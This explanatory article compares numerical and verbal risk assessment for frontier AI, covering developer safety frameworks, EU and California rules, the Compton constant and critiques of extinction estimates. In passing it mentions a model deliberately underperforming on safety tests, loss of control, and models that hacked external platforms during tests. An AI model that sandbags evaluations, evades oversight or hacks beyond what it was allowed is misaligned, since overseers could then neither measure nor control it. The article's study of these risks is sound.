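# Quantitative and qualitative risk assessment for frontier AI

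## What a risk assessment states, and what AI developers now publish

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing such a model, its developer tries to judge whether it could contribute to severe harm. The model might help a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or it might work for long periods on its own and act in ways that nobody can stop. A risk assessment is the developer's judgement and the evidence behind it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written risk assessments for decades and put probabilities in many of them, while AI developers write theirs mostly in words. Researchers, regulators and developers disagree about whether that should change.

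A risk has three parts: a scenario describing how the harm comes about, the likelihood of that scenario, and the severity of the resulting harm. Safety engineers often name only the last two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The European Union's AI Act defines it in much the same way, as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. But assessors need a scenario before they can estimate its likelihood, and since few of the feared AI disasters have ever happened, much of their work goes into describing the scenario.

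The word "combination" leaves a choice open. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, set out several readings of it, the simplest of which is expected harm. The assessor multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for each outcome, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. Under this formula, a one in a thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as the certainty of ten deaths. Many people would not treat the two alike, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that EU lawmakers did not either. They read the Act as "severity-first", meaning that the assessor first considers how bad the harm would be, and only then considers probability as a possible reason to relax the rules. Anyone who reports risk as a single figure has therefore already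 decided how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

### One cyberattack in four formats

An assessment is qualitative if it gives likelihood and severity in words, semi-quantitative if it sorts them into ordered categories, and quantitative if it gives them as numbers or probability distributions. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario that can be used to compare these formats. A criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays. The group uses an AI model to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so the group attacks more firms and succeeds more often.

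Suppose an assessor wants to report the uplift for one country over the next twelve months. Uplift means the extra damage compared with a world in which such groups have no AI. The entries below are invented.

| Format | The assessor's report |
|---|---|
| Words | AI will probably lead to more successful attacks, because a group no longer needs a skilled programmer for each campaign. Most victims would recover, but some would close. |
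| Cell of a risk matrix | Likelihood "likely", severity "moderate", rating "high" |
| Risk band | Between €10 million and €100 million of extra damage |
| Probability distribution | Median €40 million, with a 5 per cent chance of less than €8 million and a 5 per cent chance of more than €200 million |

Only the verbal report contains a reason. It is also open to different readings, since one person's "probably" means 55 per cent and another's means 95. A manager can use the matrix cell, which comes from a grid of likelihood and severity categories, to sort this risk among thirty others. The band gives the assessor's estimate only to within a factor of ten. A reader can use the distribution to calculate things that the other formats leave open. If it is lognormal, a skewed shape commonly used for financial losses, there is about a one in six chance that the damage exceeds €100 million. The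 average would be about €65 million, well above the median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it.

Producing a distribution takes more work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues that splits a scenario into how often attacks are attempted, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. If AI adds 4,000 attempted attacks a year, one in ten succeeds and each success costs €100,000, the added damage is €40 million a year. Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so specialists give a range for each one. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating this many thousands of times, and the results form the distribution. Its width depends on how unsure the specialists were about the inputs and does not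 account for any step they left out of the scenario.

An estimate can be precise without being accurate. Precision is how finely someone states an estimate, and accuracy is how close the estimate is to the truth. "€41.7 million" is more precise than "between €10 million and €100 million", but if the damage turns out to be €90 million, the range was right and the exact figure was less than half the actual damage. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from the risk-management literature that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

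Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the events they give a 10 per cent chance will happen. A single outcome reveals very little about calibration. If the damage exceeds €200 million, the assessor may be badly calibrated, or this may be the one year in twenty when damage that high is expected. A forecast can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives every firm in the country the same average chance of attack will be well calibrated but won't help any firm find out whether it is in particular danger.

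### Per conversation or per year

A probability is meaningful only when it is clear which event it refers to, in what population and over what period. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40 per cent chance of rain, which may mean that it rained on 40 per cent of similar days in the past. It may also mean that rain will fall for 40 per cent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain, or that it will fall on 40 per cent of the area. With AI, the chance that a single interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher because it builds up across all users and days.

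The arithmetic is short. Take a harm with a one in ten million chance of occurring in any one conversation. Over a billion conversations, the expected number of harms is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

A developer could truthfully publish either figure, but the two would give readers opposite impressions. The number of conversations matters as much as the rate. With ten million conversations a year, the expected number of harms is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. With one million, that chance is about 10 per cent. Both percentages assume that conversations are independent, which they may not be. If the harm depends on a trick for getting round the model's safeguards, and the trick spreads online, there may be several years without any harm and then thousands of cases in the next, though the long-run average per conversation could be the same as if the harms were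 independent.

Tests before release do not easily settle the matter. If a developer runs a million test conversations and sees no harm, a strict frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, would put the probability of harm at zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a developer who reasons this way has a motive to collect as little data as possible. Statisticians have a more cautious rule: after n independent trials without an event, the upper 95 per cent limit on its rate is about 3/n. Here the limit is three in a million, so there could still be up to 3,000 harms in a billion conversations, even on the generous assumption that real users behave like the testers. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation of probability suits them, and recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

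### What developers publish and what the law asks for

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish policies for managing the severe risks of their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that have done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frontier safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. One of the more exact thresholds, in OpenAI's 2025 framework, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. For many other thresholds, developers use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what would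 count as meaningful.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely a catastrophe is or how large it would be. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities a source of risk rather than a risk, since the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they target and how good the defences are. Thresholds are practical because a developer can test in its own laboratory whether a model can complete a hacking exercise, but cannot observe there how many attacks will result from the model's release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers treat a threshold as the point at which to stop development or withhold release, while others tie progressively stricter safety and security measures to it, and many include no safety margin for errors in the testing.

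European rules accommodate this practice. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and has confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

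The *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose final English text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, treats modelling and estimation separately. Measure 3.3 requires a company that signs the Code to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", starting from written scenarios. Measure 3.4 requires it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm", and the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The examples are a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a matrix with percentages and euros. The chapter classes the second example as qualitative, though others would call any set of ordered categories semi-quantitative.

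The developer may therefore choose between numbers and words, and "unlikely" can serve as an estimate of probability. But the estimation method must also be at least state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. If numerical methods became the accepted standard, a developer that used only words would find its choice harder to defend. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories define measurable risk tiers under Measure 4.1 of the Code. They must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates.

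California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI evaluated how much the frameworks contain beyond thresholds, and released their scores in December 2025. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for a practice the framework does not mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The median framework scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent.

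Risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a developer will accept, was among the weakest areas. On defining one, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16, xAI 13, and the other nine developers less than 10. Some had put figures on severity. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. But no developer paired a level of severity with the probability it would tolerate. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), saying that those thresholds were exploratory. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. Cohere came closest, with labels from "low" to "very high" for various harms.

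These percentages measure the frameworks against a particular ideal. The benchmark calls for a risk tolerance stated in terms of probability and severity. SaferAI researchers helped to write it, and some of them also develop quantitative risk models. A critic of such models would not mark a developer down for omitting the probability, and Meta scored 75 per cent on the narrower question of whether a framework describes unacceptable outcomes in words. Developers may also do more internally than they publish. The scores apply to frameworks from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own, in February 2026, and now issues risk reports as well. Still, none of the twelve frameworks states an acceptable probability, though readers may differ on how much that matters.

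Developers and California's lawmakers define the severity of a catastrophe in deaths and dollars, but describe its likelihood in words such as "foreseeable" and "material". Jackson and colleagues think quantitative risk models should fill this gap. Their opponents reply that a figure for something that has never happened is a guess, and that scenarios, broad bands or fixed safety requirements are a better basis for decisions. The two sides disagree about whether a developer should have to estimate numerically the probability that its model contributes to a catastrophe, and about what anyone could safely do with that estimate.

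## The case for stating explicit probabilities

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the twelve frameworks, expects the first numerical estimates of AI risk to be poor but wants developers to produce them anyway. Nuclear regulators also began with poor estimates, and SaferAI thinks reactors are safer today because regulators made them.

For years, US regulators argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, so they had no need to say how likely one was. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, and regulators had to start arguing that such accidents were very improbable. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, its first systematic attempt to calculate the odds. The analysts broke accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. Critics attacked the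 study, and in 1979 the Commission itself rejected some of the findings. SaferAI nonetheless credits it with three benefits. Plant operators had to write down previously unstated assumptions, which reviewers could then challenge one at a time. Regulators could set a numerical limit, and the Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core became less than one chance in 10,000 per year. The calculations also showed that seemingly minor events, like those that led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on.

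Some of these benefits remain even when the estimates are inaccurate. A reviewer can still find a weak assumption behind a weak estimate, and analysts can rank the causes of accidents as long as their estimates are right relative to one another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's account of its method, acknowledges that mapping the steps to harm is valuable before anyone attaches numbers to them. But a risk limit of one in 10,000 is of little use if the estimate checked against it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. SaferAI has since modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, and it warns against basing decisions on the results without further validation.

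For a regulator, the main advantage of explicit probabilities would be the ability to set a numerical limit on risk. SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues for such limits, and points out that AI changes too quickly for a regulator to keep prescribing capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Choosing a tolerable level of risk is easier, and the level can stay the same while the models change. Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would bring down an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by a single aircraft.

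### Predictions that can fail

Murray and colleagues also object to forecasts that rest on words such as "significantly", because they are hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will raise annual damage tenfold and the yearly figures barely move, reviewers know that something in the model needs fixing. Forecasters could defend a prediction of a "significant" rise against almost any figures. SaferAI worries that developers can quietly reinterpret verbal thresholds that become inconvenient.

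In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. "Critical" is the highest risk rating in OpenAI's framework. From that wording alone, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI put the chance that the model had reached that level at 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

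The falsifiability argument is stronger for frequent harms than for rare ones. Reviewers can check a predicted tenfold rise in cybercrime losses because people count those losses every year, although Murray and colleagues admit that little data so far links realised harm directly to AI. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is just as exact, but a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence against it. A forecast can also be falsifiable without a number, as in "Ransomware losses will not rise this year".

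SaferAI also objects that capability thresholds do not measure harm. Suppose a model becomes able to help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer adds a filter that stops 95 per cent of attempts to misuse it. Crossing the threshold shows that the developer needs a safeguard, but not whether this filter is good enough. Judging that requires an estimate of how many people would try and how often they would succeed. With invented figures of 200 attempts a year and a success rate of one in 1,000, the model would lead to one attack every five years without the filter and one a century with it. A government could at least debate whether one attack a century is tolerable, although nobody has observed either the number of attempts or the success rate.

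Thresholds can also miss combinations of capabilities. Murray and colleagues note that one capability may pose too little risk on its own to cause concern but become dangerous together with another. They would like developers to be able to state with 90 per cent confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark.

### What a release decision implies

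A developer that publishes no probability still has to decide whether to release its model. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a company that sets a capability threshold is "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether it realises this or not. The post describes a disagreement that its authors say they often encountered. One person considers a set of safeguards too weak because a particular scenario could kill more than a million people and seems quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5 per cent and finds that acceptable, since the risk of inaction is at least as high. Until the second person gives a figure, the two could argue about whether the safeguards are "sufficient" without discovering whether they disagree about the probability or about how much risk to accept.

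Money makes the implied probability easier to see. Suppose that releasing a model brings a gain of $100 billion if all goes well and a loss of $9.9 trillion if it leads to a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, release has positive expected value only when

(1 − p) × $0.1 trillion > p × $9.9 trillion

This holds when p is below 0.1/10, or 1 per cent. Anyone who accepts these figures, wants to maximise expected value and releases the model is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 1 per cent, even if they have never thought about it.

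The developer does not need to know the exact value of p to make this decision. If it can show that p is below 0.1 per cent, it makes no difference whether the true figure is one in 2,000 or one in two billion. A critic who can show that p is above 3 per cent has shown that the release is a bad bet. A closer estimate is needed only when the plausible values lie on both sides of 1 per cent. To justify a release, the developer therefore needs only an upper bound it can defend, rather than a point estimate or a full probability distribution.

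The bound has to be firm, though. A developer might be 95 per cent sure that it understands its model. If it does, p is 0.5 per cent, but if it doesn't, p is 20 per cent. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.5 per cent, so the release fails the test even though the developer's best guess was half the limit.

Outsiders cannot infer from a release how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, collects the whole $100 billion gain and counts only its own losses, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is about 17 per cent. It might therefore release the model even if it privately thinks a catastrophe is quite possible. It may also expect a competitor to release something similar anyway, in which case it would count only the risk that its own model adds.

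It is odd to value a catastrophe that kills people at $9.9 trillion. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Häggström assumes that a sane passenger would decline. In the release example, if the loss is ten times larger, the highest acceptable probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. People who agree about p can still disagree about the release because they value the loss differently.

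### The risks that frameworks leave out

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, attacks the frameworks on similar grounds. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, but it presents the authors' own views, not the institute's. The paper reviews five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions published between December 2023 and March 2025, some of which the developers have since replaced. None provided for assigning probabilities. The paper argues that each framework nevertheless assumes that any risk it does not address is low enough to leave out, and that no developer has justified this confidence.

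Persuasion is Collman and colleagues' clearest example. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the capability well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues accept that a developer could leave persuasion out if it had good grounds for putting the risk of catastrophe below some stated percentage, but failing to understand the risk does not provide such grounds. They add in a footnote that the promise covers each threat separately, not all of them combined. Fifty neglected threats, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, give a combined chance of almost 5 per cent.

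One proposal is that developers "show their work". Each would estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a dangerous capability and how much remaining risk it would accept, and would explain where the figures come from. Rough figures such as "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would be enough, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 0.2% chance. Where DeepMind's framework relies on tests to give a warning in time, DeepMind would state either the probability that the tests fail or an upper bound on it, which the release decision also needs.

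A developer that relies on its framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release cannot fairly say that the framework is only a list of things to test for and makes no claim about anything else. The authors think extinction-level disasters are very likely, and they expect honest estimates to show that further scaling is reckless, but someone who expected the numbers to be low could make the same request.

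### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. In a story the paper calls apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test in July 1945 because he and his colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000.

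Tegmark thinks AI companies owe the public a similar calculation. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. "They have to calculate the percentage." He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and did the calculation, the results would create political pressure for safety measures. The article gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times lower than the paper's, so the two sources disagree even about the precedent. It also reports that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat to humanity. The paper is more cautious. It measures how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in a few simplified games, and leaves estimating the constant to future work with more realistic tests.

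Engels and colleagues also work out what happens if people take the gamble repeatedly. Let p be the chance of permanently losing control each time a new AI system has to be brought under oversight, and τ the time between one such occasion and the next. The probability of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With one occasion a year and p at 10 per cent, the chance of keeping control falls to 50 per cent in about six and a half years. With p at 1 per cent, this takes 69 years. The formula keeps p constant, although people might get better at oversight with practice, or the systems might become harder to oversee.

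Experts disagree widely about p, which Engels and colleagues take as a reason to measure it. They cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it negligible; Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who puts it at 10 to 20 per cent; and Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the default outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda to which Tegmark contributed, likewise recommends combining several methods of control and trying to quantify the probability that they succeed together.

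In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He says their chief executives admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". These executives have stated probabilities, but Russell is still dissatisfied because they gave no reasoning that anyone could examine. He describes his own limit as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors, but it is ten thousand times stricter than the US benchmark for core damage. However, a reactor core can melt without killing anyone, as one did at Three Mile Island, while humanity might never recover from losing control of AI.

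### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Tegmark argued for a similar rule in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025. As with a new medicine, the company would quantify the harms and benefits of its system, and independent experts with no money at stake would decide whether to approve it. His opponent Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that its aircraft will never crash, but instead set standards for the parts, such as the chemistry of an engine's turbines, and for how the firms that make them manage risk. Tegmark replied that the government still wants to know how many hours an aircraft flies, on average, before a failure. The two descriptions are compatible, because aviation has a numerical target and manufacturers know their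 parts well enough to show that they meet it.

AI developers know far less about how their models can fail than nuclear and aerospace engineers know about their systems. Jackson and colleagues, who favour quantitative risk models, acknowledge that older methods work in those industries because engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. A reactor has a known set of pumps, valves and pipes, and operators keep records of how often each kind breaks. A frontier model has general-purpose abilities and operates in open-ended settings, so nobody can list its failures in advance. Its errors may look like correct answers, and a new version can change the probability of failure before assessors have finished evaluating the old one. Collman and colleagues add that a capable model might deliberately do badly on the tests meant to measure it.

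When assessors add up the risks from the pathways they have identified, they count any pathway they missed as zero. Even if every estimate is accurate, the total is a lower bound on the risk, but a developer needs an upper bound to justify a release. Adding an explicit allowance for unanticipated pathways, of the kind Collman and colleagues suggest, would account for the missing risk. This allowance would rest almost entirely on judgement, and for a new kind of system it could easily be the largest figure in the sum.

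## The case that the numbers are guesses with false precision

An allowance for unanticipated pathways has to come from somebody's judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that every published probability that AI will cause human extinction also comes from somebody's judgement. If they predicted an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to do this with AI forecasts because most percentages they see come from a sound method, and they assume that these do too.

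### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to past cases, a theory or their own judgement. Car insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. The group they choose for comparison is called a reference class. It might be all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been the first of its kind, but could also count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement.

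AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters estimate the risk from other reference classes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried several classes and ways of combining them. The resulting probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700.

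A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, plus a few assumptions from physics, give the energy at which an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and cause agriculture to collapse. The frequency of impacts above that energy is the risk of catastrophe.

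Extrapolation is much less reliable without physics behind it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls by a constant factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent, which determines how steeply the line falls, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, a change of 1.5 in the exponent alters the answer by a factor of

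10^(1.5 × 7) ≈ 30 billion

Even the asteroid estimate has a gap, because we have no data on how likely people are to deflect an asteroid they see coming. With AI, most of the unknowns are also about what people will do, such as what engineers will invent and how governments will respond. Some researchers have modelled when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimate, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

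Where past cases and theory fall short, forecasters rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement cannot supply the information that both lack, and only spares forecasters from explaining their estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from experienced forecasters, and the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. A good forecasting record may not justify trust, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and the usual scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate very rare events. Forecasters would still need judgement if they had better models, because no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

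### How to recognise false precision

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Even a round number like "10 per cent" is falsely precise if the evidence fits 0.1 per cent equally well, and so is a range like "between 5 and 20 per cent". One test is to redo the estimate by another defensible method and see whether the result falls within the stated range. Freitas Groff's estimates would fail this test unless the range was very wide.

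A survey that titotal describes produced an even larger gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of these answers must be badly wrong, though specialists who have thought about the question for years might be harder to sway.

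People may also choose a moderate number to sound modest. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 per cent, because anything much lower would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are also biased upwards. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. Some forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction. If most forecasters share a bias, averaging their estimates does not remove it. A bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections, but extinction forecasts can't be checked against repeated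 outcomes. The argument is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure the bias, and selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who is convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to work on it.

### The estimate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considers the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*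 (Maxwell, 2026).

Many people treated the post as a public-relations blunder or as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes part of the reaction to language. Inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to outsiders it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

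Gold (2026), a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* to putting a number on the risk. Gold argues that nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, whereas epidemiologists forecasting Covid had earlier outbreaks to study, yet most people assume that a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate. Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning the public and explaining what could go wrong, but without a figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, cites Narayanan and Kapoor and calls Hubinger's estimate "a hunch with a percent sign".

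Hubinger's wording was looser than much of the coverage suggested. Hubinger wrote ">10%", which sets a minimum but no maximum, while Maxwell's headline has "10%". Shendruk quotes the post correctly but then restates it as a chance of more than 10 per cent "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Still, the minimum is a strong claim. It rules out 1 per cent, and the post does not explain why. The lack of a plan for alignment is a reason to worry, but someone could give the same reason for an estimate of 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

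More evidence has emerged since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Maxwell notes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. These incidents are relevant to whether developers can control their models, but there is no agreed way to turn them into a probability of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

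Following Gold's advice might not have calmed the public. Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" included no probability, but his resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. That phrase avoids false precision, but it is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "critical" rating.

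### Why the guesses matter for policy

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone betting on a horse. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy it should not impose such restrictions on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them. This would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from open models. If a minister justified the rule by citing a 10 per cent chance of extinction, those affected could ask why the figure was not 0.1 per cent, and the minister would be unable to say.

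Cost-benefit analysis makes the problem worse, because it multiplies the guessed probability by an enormous loss. With 8 billion lives at stake, a probability of 1 per cent gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, and 0.01 per cent gives 800,000. Any error in the guess changes the result by the same factor. Some people count everyone who might ever be born. If that were 10 million billion people, a one in a trillion chance of extinction would still mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything a believer gives up in life. They worry that a made-up 1 per cent could persuade a government to stop AI development altogether.

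The comparison with Pascal applies only if the probability is tiny. Freitas Groff's lowest estimate is 1 in 10,000, and people routinely pay to prevent accidents less likely than that. But Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this estimate as a minimum, since they think the reference classes behind it have too little in common with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of extinction forecasts in public policy because the current ones are unreliable and lack justification, though they accept that this could in theory change. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities to unique events, such as people landing on Mars before 2050, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They ask forecasters only to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing. They think forecasts may help companies, and that governments could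 use forecasts of economic effects or well-defined AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on those.

Much of the case for explicit probabilities holds even if this argument is right. A developer could still estimate the risk of its own release, and Murray and colleagues could still model losses from cybercrime. But the argument does count against a legal limit on the probability of extinction, because the regulator would have to defend an estimate every time it enforced the limit.

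### Forecasts without a clear reference class

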